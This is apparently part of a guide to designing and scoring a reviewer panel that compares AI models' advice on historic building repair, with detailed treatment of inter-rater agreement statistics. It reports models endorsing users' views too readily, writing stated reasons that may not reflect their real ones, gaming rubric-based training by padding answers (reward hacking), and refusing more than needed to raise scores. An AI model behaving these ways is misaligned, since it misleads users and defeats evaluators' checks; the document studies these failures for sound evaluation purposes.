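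| Uncertainty | A general caution, such as advice to see a doctor | Says what is uncertain and why | Separates the established from the probable, the possible and the unresolved |
| Clarity and structure | Important content is there but hard to find | Clear but too long | Organised so that the user can take it in easily |

The anchor for a 2 on uncertainty is especially useful because a model can end every answer with "consult a conservation professional" without indicating to the owner which part of the advice is doubtful.

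This rubric has no agreement figures because nobody has yet tested whether reviewers apply it consistently. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their anchors provisional. They also note that an older tool for assessing human trainees' reasoning achieved only fair to good reliability, even with trained examiners. The charity can borrow the rubric's wording but will have to measure its own reviewers' agreement. *CLExEval* (2026), another clinical rubric, likewise scores the depth of the justification separately from the clarity of the writing, so a well-written answer with thin reasons still scores low on justification.

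For the charity, a single scale could combine these ideas:

> **Explanation quality**
>
> Treat the factual claims as true, because you rate them under accuracy. Choose the first description that fits.
>
> - 1: The answer gives no reason that the owner could follow.
> - 2: It gives reasons, but they don't lead to the recommendation.
> - 3: The reasons lead to the recommendation, but the answer doesn't say what is uncertain.
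> - 4: It says what is uncertain, but not what another competent practitioner might recommend and why.
> - 5: The reasons lead to the recommendation, and the answer says what is uncertain and what another competent practitioner might recommend and why.

On this scale, an answer that makes a faulty inference gets a 2 whether it is frank about its uncertainty or completely confident, so reviewers should also tick which of the qualities are present. Some questions have no serious rival view, such as whether a listed building needs consent, and the organiser should mark these before rating starts. Jiang and colleagues sensibly treat a quality as inapplicable only if the question doesn't call for it, never just because the answer left it out.

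The scale also requires a conservative repairer to give a 5 to a well-argued case for recarving the figure, which the halo effect makes difficult.

### Faithfulness

The scale omits faithfulness because reviewers can't judge it from the text. A model may produce its recommendation for one reason and then write a different, more presentable one. Jiang and colleagues use the term "expressed clinical reasoning" to make clear that their scores describe only the written reasoning. They also cite research in which models often mispredicted how a change to a prompt would affect their own answers, so asking a model for its real reasons wouldn't establish whether its explanation was faithful.

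The charity can partly test whether a stated reason affected a model's recommendation. If Model A's explanation for choosing a mortar is that the tower is exposed, the charity can ask the same question about a sheltered tower. It should ask each version several times, because a model's answers vary between runs. If Model A recommends the same mortar with the same confidence for both towers, exposure probably had little to do with the choice. This isn't conclusive, because another reason could have been enough to produce the same recommendation even if exposure also mattered. The charity should run this experiment as a separate study and not ask reviewers to guess the result on their form.

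### When the answer agrees with the owner

Explanation quality is hardest to judge when an answer agrees with what the owner already believes. Suppose an owner writes that the last builder's cement pointing has made the wall damp and asks how to remove it. Model B replies warmly that the owner is right and clearly explains how cement traps moisture, but doesn't mention that a leaking gutter could cause the same damp patch. The owner will probably like this answer, and the diagnosis may be correct.

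In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of agreement in emotional support. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model replied to each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Model judges scored how far each reply soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the writer's own view. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend endorsed the writer's view more and offered fewer alternatives, whereas the therapist did the opposite.

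Lay people gave the friend and therapist roles similar overall ratings. The researchers asked 94 American adults to rate the helpfulness of a selection of the replies from 0 to 4, and the averages were 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no role. When participants looked for specific behaviours, their majority vote identified only 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained experts had both found. Participants could tell the roles apart to some extent, correctly guessing which one had produced a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

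So a survey of satisfied users wouldn't have revealed the difference that interested the experts. But the experts themselves often disagreed about endorsement. Their weighted kappa for it was only 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for offering alternatives. The 30 instances include only those on which both experts agreed, which makes the experts look more in agreement than they were. With so few instances, the lay participants' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. These participants were also reading replies to strangers. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they point out that it can be appropriate, for instance when somebody really has been treated unfairly.

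That last point probably explains some of the experts' difficulty, because they can't decide whether a reply agrees too readily without a view on whether the person is right. The charity can make the judgement easier by asking them two narrower questions: "Do the facts in the owner's question establish the cause?" and "Is there another cause that you would check first?" If the facts establish that cement is to blame, Model B's explanation earns a 3 because it gives good reasons but doesn't mention uncertainty. If they don't, it earns a 2 because it presents a possible cause as certain.

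### Verifiability

The charity's draft scale for verifiability counts how many of an answer's important claims come with a source or a test. That measures how checkable an answer looks. To find out what happens when somebody actually follows the references, the charity needs four checks:

- Does the source exist?
- Can the reader get to it?
- Does it support the claim?
- Does it carry weight in the field?

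*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, draws similar distinctions and warns that a list of sources often shows only whether the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

The checks can give different results for the same reference. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, two reviewers followed every citation and sorted it into one of four groups. Some sources were real and contained the information, and others were real but didn't contain it. Some links led to a different page from the one the chatbot had named, but that page did contain the information. In the rest, both the source and the information were wrong. A reviewer who only checked whether the links worked would have missed most of these differences.

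Suppose Model A's advice on the tower depends on four claims, and each has a reference with a page or section number:

| Claim | Source | Exists | Reachable | Supports the claim | Carries weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pointing traps water in soft stone | A heritage body's guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This lime mortar survives hard frosts | The manufacturer's data sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
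| Masons should not repoint after October | An out-of-print handbook | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Similar towers have lasted thirty years | A journal article | No | – | – | – |

On the draft scale, this answer scores 5, because every claim comes with a document and a page. If the charity counts only claims whose source exists, is reachable and supports them, two of the four remain. The answer then scores 4 if the claim about frost is the one that would do the most damage if wrong. If the source must also carry weight, only one claim remains and the score falls to 2. The charity should therefore keep the five-point scale but state which checks a claim must pass. Requiring the first three and reporting weight separately would be best, because conservators are more likely to disagree about weight.

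The work of checking sources can also be divided. An assistant can find out whether a source exists and whether an owner could get it without paying or visiting a specialist library. Somebody has to read the relevant page to see whether it supports the claim. The only step that always needs a practitioner is judging how much weight the source deserves.

### What citation studies have found

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, ran the first three checks on five models of the time. They generated 1,200 medical questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They split the models' answers into separate statements, and GPT-4, the model judge, compared each statement with every source in the same answer.

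When GPT-4 answered with web search, 99% of its links worked, but its sources supported only 69% of its statements, and 54% of its answers had support for every statement. Without web search, 69% of its links worked and 23% of its answers had full support. For Google's Gemini Pro, also without web search, the figures were 41% and 8%. These models are long out of date, but the results still show how much a score depends on what is checked, since the same system scored 99% on working links and 54% on fully supported answers.

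Judging whether a source supports a statement is also partly subjective. Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and any two of them agreed on 85.2% of the pairs on average. For example, a passage may support a claim for adults but not for children, and readers will differ on whether to accept it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that physicians agreed less on evidence application than on evidence matching. Individual physicians' kappa was between 0.64 and 0.81 for matching and between 0.48 and 0.69 for application.

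In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They used a specialised model to check whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results, supported the statements they were cited for. The model found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. It had been stricter than human readers on a sample of 100 statements, so the researchers adjusted the estimate to about 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all the statements in the Overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

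One unsupported statement, an Overview's instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, appeared on none of the cited pages. For another 10.9% of statements, the researchers found no support on the pages they could open and couldn't open at least one other. They left these statements undecided, and the charity should do the same when an assistant can't obtain a book.

The difference between the 56.7% and GPT-4's 69% does not show that citations have got worse, because the two studies used different questions and judged support differently. Wu and colleagues accepted support from any source in the answer, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to the particular statement. Wu and colleagues' results also varied greatly with the type of question. GPT-4 with web search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages,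 but only about 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts.

Neither study measured weight as a practitioner would. Agnoli and colleagues scored web pages for signs of credibility such as a qualified author, a date and a declaration of interests. The pages that Overviews cited scored slightly lower than ordinary search results on four of six measures. But a manufacturer's data sheet could show all three signs of credibility and conservators might still not trust it on frost. In Wu and colleagues' study, about 90% of the sources were American on average, and an American source may be reliable on the chemistry of lime but useless on British planning law.

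Even a source that passes all four checks may not be where the model got its claim. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Overviews may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. The owner can still check the claim against the source, so this doesn't affect verifiability, but it is a reason not to treat citations as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### A well-sourced answer from one school

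Suppose Model A advises against recarving the worn figure and cites four publications, all by conservative repairers. Every source exists, is easy to obtain and supports the claim it is cited for. A conservative repairer would consider all four credible. A restorer might agree but object that the answer implies the profession has only one opinion.

This answer deserves a high score for verifiability because the owner can check everything it says. It doesn't explain what a restorer would recommend, but the scale for explanation quality already accounts for that omission by limiting such answers to a 4. Jiang and colleagues advise reviewers to record each error once and to lower a second score only if the error has a separate consequence for that criterion. Without such a rule, restorers would probably take marks off both criteria and conservative repairers off neither.

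The reviewer should compare each source with the exact wording of the claim it is cited for. A SPAB publication is enough to support "SPAB opposes recarving", but four publications from one school don't support "Conservators oppose recarving", which is a claim about the whole profession. An answer that makes the broader claim on that evidence should get a lower verifiability rating.

The charity can make one-sided sourcing visible by asking reviewers whether each source would persuade restorers, conservative repairers or both, instead of asking for a yes or no on its weight. Reviewers can then easily spot an answer whose sources would all persuade the same school, without anyone having to decide which school is right.

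### Instruction adherence

Instruction adherence is whether the answer does what the question asked. Some constraints are explicit, such as "in under 200 words" or "using only reversible methods". Others are implied. An owner who mentions that the family lives in the house presumably doesn't want to move out for a month, and someone who describes the mortar as "the crumbly stuff" needs an answer in plain language.

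Even an explicit constraint can be hard to check. Anyone can count words, but conservators may disagree about whether a lime repair is reversible. Before anyone sees the answers, the organiser should list the constraints for each question and mark which ones a non-specialist could check, such as the word count, the requested format, whether there is a recommendation for each item the owner asked about, and whether the answer avoids methods the owner ruled out.

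Reviewers can agree almost perfectly on checks of this sort. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks from ten sectors, including construction, law and healthcare. An AI agent receives a set of files and must usually produce a finished document. In one task, the agent must trace staff movements between 15 departments from charts and present them in a two-sheet workbook. Tasks have about 71 criteria on average. For each task, a professional with at least five years' experience wrote the criteria, and a second expert in the same job reviewed them.

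To measure agreement, three experts independently marked the same 50 finished pieces of work, one per task, giving each criterion a pass or a fail without knowing which model had produced the work. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of the judgements. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.996.

Singh and colleagues say they expected this, because each criterion specifies something objective, such as a calculated value with a tolerance, a required field or a formatting rule. The task writer had already decided what a good workbook would contain, so the experts didn't have to. The 99.8% figure therefore shows that professionals can apply a detailed key consistently, but not that three of them would have written the same key. The study also covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, so minor formatting checks might produce a different figure.

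Judgements of substance are less consistent. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers to medical questions were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. Krippendorff's alpha for their judgements of question difficulty was only 0.208. The gap between these results and MKA's is in the expected direction, but it can't be attributed entirely to the type of criterion because the tasks and reviewers also differ.

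The same should happen on the charity's panel. A restorer and a conservative repairer who will never agree about the figure can both see that an answer is 260 words when the owner asked for 200. Because these checks need no conservation knowledge, the charity doesn't need its conservators to do them. Counting words takes only a short program. Singh and colleagues' model judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of judgements, although it passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had failed.

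Routine constraints may do little to distinguish two current models. Four older models had all reliably met the same nearly 6,400 of MKA's 14,284 criteria, and the four newer models tested each scored between 95% and 96.4% on these. The newer models differed more on the harder criteria, where they scored between 50% and 57%. The charity should still include the simple checks, because a failure would matter to an owner, but both models may well pass nearly all of them.

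Jiang and colleagues' scale for following instructions has anchors only for 1, 3 and 5, and they advise anyone who uses it to define the missing points first or use just three categories. The charity's version could be:

> **Instruction adherence**
>
> This rating is based on the list of constraints for this question.
>
> - 1: The answer doesn't attempt what the owner asked for.
> - 2: It breaks an explicit constraint, and the owner would have to ask again.
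> - 3: It breaks an explicit constraint, but the owner could use it as it is.
> - 4: It meets every explicit constraint but misses an implied one.
> - 5: It meets every constraint on the list.
> - Justified departure: Good practice required the answer to depart from the instruction.

### Instructions that a good practitioner wouldn't follow

The last option is for requests like this: "Tell me how to sandblast the soot off my limestone front. Just the steps, no warnings." Model A gives seven accurate steps and no warnings. Model B declines, explains in two sentences that blasting would destroy the stone's surface, and describes a gentler method. On a literal reading, Model A scores 5 and Model B scores 1, even though conservators would strongly object to Model A's answer.

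Jiang and colleagues reserve their top score for answers that follow every instruction "without compromising clinical safety". That rules out a 5 for Model A but doesn't specify a score for Model B. If Model B automatically got a 5, a model could raise its average by finding reasons to refuse. The charity can avoid both problems by recording Model B's answer as a justified departure and leaving it out of the instruction-adherence average. Under this approach, Model A would get a 5 for doing what the owner asked but fail the separate yes/no question about irreversible damage. The charity should also report the number of justified departures, because a model that often departs from instructions is a different product from one that rarely does.

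Reviewers also need to check whether the model refused more than it had to. If the owner had asked for the risks of sandblasting in one paragraph, the model would have had no reason to refuse under good practice. If the owner had asked for a quick way to clean limestone and wanted no warnings, the model could have given a safe method and added the one warning that mattered. Most owners would forgive that extra sentence, even though it departs from the instruction.

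Reviewers will agree less on these cases than on word counts, because they have to decide what good practice requires. Both schools reject sandblasting soft limestone, but they may differ if the owner of the worn figure writes, "I've decided to have it recarved. How should I brief the carver?" A restorer would expect an answer, while a conservative repairer might think that a responsible adviser has to challenge the decision first. If Model B challenges it, one reviewer will see a justified departure and the other a model that ignored its instructions. Their ratings for instruction adherence would then reflect their disagreement about recarving. The charity should use "justified departure" only where reviewers from both schools would accept it, and report the other cases separately as contested. If it later adds a model judge, it should test the judge on these cases in particular, since a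 model may weigh obedience differently from a practitioner.

### Why these scores can't stand in for accuracy

Perfect agreement among reviewers that a link works is no evidence that the advice beside it is sound. Reviewers agree about word limits and working links, and these checks take little effort. Accuracy scores have low agreement and long comments, which make them look less reliable. An organiser who ranks criteria by agreement will therefore be tempted to rely on the word-limit and link checks over the accuracy scores.

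Agnoli and colleagues could test the connection directly because physicians had written scoring criteria for their questions. A model judge scored the Overviews against these criteria, and they earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The share of an Overview's statements that its sources supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with its accuracy score. Overviews without sources scored about the same on accuracy and completeness combined (40.4%) as those with sources (39.2%).

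This doesn't prove that sources never help, because both measurements were automated and errors in either could hide a real relationship. Much of the result also follows from the fact that about 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost were for missing content, which can't be found by checking an answer's claims against its sources. Still, using support from sources to pick out the accurate Overviews would have worked no better than chance.

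The gap can widen when developers train a model to score well on a list of checks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on a rubric for medical consultations gained five points for covering the listed items but lost 28 for appropriateness, measured on physicians' criteria not used in training. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), similar training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Other language models, not practitioners, scored the answers in that study. Both papers conclude that the rubric was at fault because it rewarded coverage without penalising the harm the extra text did to the answer.

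The charity can't know what rubrics the developers of Models A and B used to train them. A model that has learned to supply references, headings and routine caveats would score well on three of the charity's four criteria even if its advice was poor.

Adding more easy checks makes the problem worse. With four equally weighted criteria, accuracy counts for a quarter of the total. Suppose the organiser adds eight yes/no checks on format and links, because reviewers readily agree on them, and gives each the same weight. Accuracy then counts for only a twelfth, and the total becomes more reliable but less informative about whether to follow the advice. The charity should report accuracy separately, show the reviewers' disagreement in full, and never substitute the other scores for accuracy where the panel is split.

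## Measuring agreement between reviewers

To show how far its conservators disagree about accuracy, the charity needs a measure of inter-rater agreement, which is how closely reviewers' ratings of the same items match. Researchers use several measures, and two of them can give 0.29 and 0.91 for the same ratings, so an organiser has to know what each one compares before quoting it.

### Correcting for chance

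Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same rating. With a larger panel, it is the share of reviewer pairs whose ratings match. If five of the six conservators pass an answer and one fails it, 10 of the 15 pairs match, so agreement on that answer is 67%.

Everyone understands a percentage, but it includes matches that would have happened anyway. Two reviewers who each passed 90% of answers at random would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

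> κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator, A − C, is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator, 1 − C, is the most there could have been. To find C, the organiser multiplies the two reviewers' shares of answers in each category and adds the products. In the example, C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the reviewers agreed on 91% of the answers, kappa would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5.

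Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. A becomes the average share of matching pairs, and C is the sum of each category's squared share of all ratings. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures.

### Ordered scores and missing ratings

Neither kappa accounts for how far apart two scores are, so a 4 against a 5 counts as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which applies to two reviewers using an ordered scale, weights each disagreement by the distance between the scores. Linear weights grow in proportion to that distance. Quadratic weights grow with its square, so they penalise large gaps more heavily.

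Krippendorff's alpha (α) works with any number of reviewers and almost any kind of scale:

> α = 1 − D ÷ E

D is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. E is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings of all the items. The organiser chooses how to measure a difference. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 if the two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is the square of the gap between them. For ranks, it depends on how many of the ratings lie between the two ranks.

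Krippendorff's alpha depends on whether the ratings are treated as category names, ranks or numerical scores. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a small example with four reviewers, twelve items and seven missing ratings. Alpha is 0.743 for category names, 0.815 for ranks and 0.849 for numerical scores. Because alpha allows for missing ratings, it suits the charity, whose reviewers can tick "cannot assess".

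Alpha pools the two reviewers' ratings before calculating chance agreement, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate. The two measures are therefore not quite mathematically equivalent for two reviewers and unordered categories, although James describes them that way. Their results are usually close, but they can diverge when one reviewer fails far more answers than the other.

In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), measured agreement was higher when close ratings received partial credit. The paper tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, and three reviewers rated its answers from 0 to 2. Alpha for ordered scores, which gives partial credit, was 0.894 for groundedness and 0.687 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa was lower on both. On correctness, the reviewers often split between a 1 and a 2, which Fleiss' kappa counts as complete disagreement.

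### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores. It divides the variation in the ratings into three parts: differences between items (I), differences in the reviewers' severity (R) and everything left over (N), such as a reviewer's unusual view of one answer. The ICC for one reviewer is the share that reflects the items:

> ICC for one reviewer = I ÷ (I + R + N)

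If the charity plans to use the average of k reviewers, their individual quirks partly cancel out:

> ICC for the panel average = I ÷ (I + (R + N) ÷ k)

Both formulas have a "consistency" version that leaves out R. This version is appropriate when every reviewer rates every item and only the ranking of the items matters. The version with R measures absolute agreement, which the charity needs if a score of 2 must mean the same thing no matter which reviewer gave it.

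*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial that uses simulated data, in which three human reviewers score 120 requests written by learners of English. The variance in scores is 0.871 between requests and 0.145 between reviewers, with a residual variance of 0.391. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer is 0.62 for absolute agreement and 0.69 for consistency. For the average of all three reviewers, the figures rise to 0.83 and 0.87. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.87" may be giving the figure for an average, when the individual reviewers' scores are much less reliable.

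An ordinary correlation also doesn't show whether one reviewer scores more harshly than another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve model judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores, yet the harshest and most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose Kishore's three raters behaved exactly as before, but the requests were more alike, so that the variance between requests, *I*, fell to a quarter of its value. The consistency ICC for one reviewer would drop from 0.69 to 0.36. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives this restricted range as the reason not to interpret agreement within a narrow band of quality. If both of the charity's models write good answers, the charity's ICC could be low for the same reason.

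The table lists the formulas together. It includes Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance.

| Measure | Formula | Suitable data and design |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A = matching pairs ÷ all pairs | Categories, or scores that have to match exactly |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − C) ÷ (1 − C), where C adds up the products of the two reviewers' shares | Two reviewers, unordered categories |
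| Fleiss' kappa | (A − C) ÷ (1 − C), where C adds up the squares of the pooled shares | Three or more reviewers, unordered categories, no missing ratings |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected) | Two reviewers, ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D ÷ E | Two or more reviewers, any scale, missing ratings allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | (A − C) ÷ (1 − C), where C adds up share × (1 − share) for each category and divides by the number of categories minus 1 | Two or more reviewers, unordered categories, especially if one category dominates |
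| ICC, one reviewer | I ÷ (I + R + N) | Numerical scores that users will take from a single reviewer |
| ICC, panel average | I ÷ (I + (R + N) ÷ k) | Numerical scores that the organiser will average |

### When nearly every answer passes

Suppose two reviewers judge whether each of 100 answers is acceptable, and they disagree about eight. The agreement is 92% whatever the other 92 answers are like, but kappa is not:

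| | Mostly acceptable answers | An even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says "unacceptable" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says "unacceptable" | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the first set of 100 answers, each reviewer passes 94, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. The reviewers agree on 92 answers, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. In the second set, they also agree on 92 of 100 answers, but each passes 50, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84. Kappa differs between the sets because it depends on how common each category is, which statisticians call the prevalence problem.

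In a more extreme case from *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008), two raters agreed on 94.4% of 125 people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was −0.03. Gwet regards this as a fault in the statistic and shows how it arises. Two reviewers who each classified 95% of answers correctly and made their mistakes independently would agree on 90.5% of answers, however many of the answers were acceptable. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa would be 0.81 if half the answers were unacceptable, 0.45 if 5% were and 0.14 if 1% were.

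Gwet's remedy, AC1, assumes that chance agreement can occur only when at least one reviewer guesses, and that a guess between two categories produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of all ratings in one category. The estimate is 1 if the ratings split evenly and close to 0 if nearly all of them are the same. Chance agreement is half this estimate. In the first set, it is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

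AC1's weakness is that it assumes lopsided ratings mean little guessing. Suppose two tired reviewers each fail 6% of the answers at random, without reading any. They would agree on about 89% of the answers. Their kappa would be 0, which is correct because they agree only by chance, but their AC1 would be 0.87.

Artstein describes a similar problem in a chapter on annotation. In a set of scientific texts, about 200 of some 19,000 words indicated that a gene had been renamed. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would agree on 98% of the words but on none of the renamings. Their AC1 would also be about 0.98 by Gwet's formula.

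Gwet's model assumes that a reviewer who isn't guessing puts the item in its true category, so two reviewers who are both certain can never disagree. In fields with no agreed ground truth, however, reviewers can both be certain and disagree, as a restorer and a conservative repairer do about the worn figure. The charity can still calculate AC1, but Gwet's justification for it doesn't cover such disagreements.

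Which figure is more useful depends on what the ratings are for. If "unacceptable" means that the advice would cause irreversible damage, the charity mainly wants to know whether reviewers spot the same dangerous answers. In the first set, the two reviewers failed ten answers between them, but both failed only two of those. Kappa reflects this weak agreement on failures, which AC1 hides. If the charity only wants to know how often a second reviewer would give the same verdict as the first, 92% is the right figure and kappa understates their agreement. Printing the four counts lets readers see both the overall agreement and the agreement on failures.

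### Two out of three experts

A similar gap appears in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Seven specialists from a Johannesburg university appraised 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans, with three specialists reading each paper. At least two of the three gave the same answer on 310 of the 336 multiple-choice questions (92%), but alpha was only 0.34. The researchers judged that alpha didn't reflect the broader pattern, replaced it with their own measures and described the experts' agreement as strong.

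Agreement between two out of three reviewers is a weak standard. It is guaranteed on a yes/no question, because there are only two possible answers. The questions about whether a paper met a criterion for causing cancer had four options (fulfilled, refuted, uncertain or not examined). If three reviewers chose at random, at least two would match 62.5% of the time. If each independently chose the same favourite option 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random from the other three, at least two would match 93% of the time, but alpha would be about zero.

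The alpha of 0.34 may understate how much the experts agreed, though. They seldom marked a criterion as fulfilled, and that imbalance probably lowered alpha. All three experts gave the same answer to most of the 336 questions. They directly contradicted one another on only four, where one expert thought the findings supported a link to cancer and another thought they refuted it. The experts agreed less than the 92% figure suggests, but most of their disagreements were mild.

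Experts agreed much less on the questions that allowed several answers. They sometimes chose opposite options, such as "appropriate methodology" and "inappropriate methodology", for the same part of a paper. The researchers attributed this mainly to the question format and left these questions out of the analysis. They may be right about the format, but leaving out the questions with the most disagreement also makes the remaining set look more reliable.

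### Negative alpha

Krippendorff's alpha falls below zero when ratings of the same item differ more than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Krippendorff attributes negative values to sampling error or systematic disagreement. Reviewers may be reacting against one another, but a consistent difference in how harshly they rate can also make alpha negative.

Suppose one conservator scores every answer 2 and two others score every answer 4. For each answer, the squared differences between the three pairs of scores are 4, 4 and 0, so their mean, D, is 2.67. In the whole pool, a third of the scores are 2s and two-thirds are 4s. Two scores drawn at random differ four times in nine, and the squared difference is then 4, so E is 4 × 4/9, or 1.78. Alpha is 1 − 2.67 ÷ 1.78, or −0.5. With 80 answers, the exact figure is −0.49.

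Two scores drawn at random differ less than two scores for the same answer, because the random pair can come from the same person. Scores for the same answer always come from different people, one of whom is harsh.

These three conservators also did not distinguish between the answers. Suppose instead that they score half the answers 1, 3 and 3 and the other half 3, 5 and 5. The harsh conservator still scores two points below the others, but alpha rises to about 0.3. All three now agree perfectly on which answers are better, so the consistency ICC is 1. An organiser who gets a low or negative alpha should therefore compare the reviewers' average scores before concluding that they disagree about the answers.

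### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial" agreement. The word comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, and they called its divisions arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, prints their scale beside Altman's 1991 adaptation. A kappa of 0.7 is "substantial" on the original scale and "good" on Altman's, while 0.1 is "slight" on the original and "poor" on Altman's. The notes add that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings.

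Another popular threshold is 0.8, with values from 0.67 to 0.8 considered tolerable. It comes from a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, in which researchers code texts and look for correlations between the codes. Correlations tended to be statistically insignificant when the coding's reliability was below 0.8. This was practical advice for content analysis, and a charity can't use it to work out how much agreement it needs to compare two models.

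Other researchers use different thresholds. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), which compared three model judges, treats a kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement and notes that many texts require 0.80. James reports that medical and psychological researchers often want an ICC above 0.75.

A cut-off for one statistic also can't serve for another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* calculated both statistics for clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. One pair's diagnoses gave a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". An author who chooses the statistic after seeing the results can therefore often choose how the agreement is described. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying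 Landis and Koch's scale to AC1, but *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, uses 0.80 as the threshold for excellent agreement on both statistics.

The charity would do better to judge alpha by the decision it has to make. An alpha of 0.5 might be enough to compare two models' average scores over 40 questions, since averaging over reviewers and questions removes much of the noise. It wouldn't be enough to let a single conservator decide whether a particular answer is safe to send to an owner. The organiser should write down any threshold, and the reason for it, before the ratings come in.

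### Does high agreement mean good measurement?

Reports of panel evaluations often infer from high agreement that the ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. The argument is that the reviewers rated independently and would be unlikely to agree so closely unless they were all responding to the same thing, and that this thing is the quality named in the rubric.

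If reviewers agree more often than chance would predict, the organiser can reasonably infer that their judgements have a common cause. The inference that this cause is the quality they were asked to judge is weaker, because they may all be responding to something else.

Reviewers who agree may share a bias. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies work out why pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. The possible reasons included a slip in carrying out the right method and a gap in understanding. Each pair of models agreed well, with kappas of 0.755 to 0.781, but their agreement with a reference that two researchers had settled by discussion was only 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the three models did no better, at 0.568.

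The models shared a tendency to diagnose a gap in understanding, and averaging across models can't remove an error they all make. In one extract, a pupil had given two correct steps when the recording became unclear. The researchers decided that nobody could tell what had gone wrong, but all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding.

The human reference also has limits. The two researchers initially disagreed about 29 of the 100 extracts (kappa = 0.588), so the models may have been right and the researchers wrong in some cases. But the models declined to give a diagnosis about half as often as the researchers did, and the unclear recording shows why that is a fault. The comparison can't establish the models' true error rate, but it does show that their agreement with one another was a poor guide to it.

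Kishore's tutorial demonstrates the same point with a deliberately added bias. For each standard deviation increase in response length, the simulated model judges' scores rose by about 0.23 points relative to the human raters' scores, on a scale of 0 to 5. Repeated runs of the same model had an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, and the models' combined scores correlated with the human average at 0.88. None of the agreement statistics revealed the bias, which Kishore found only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length.

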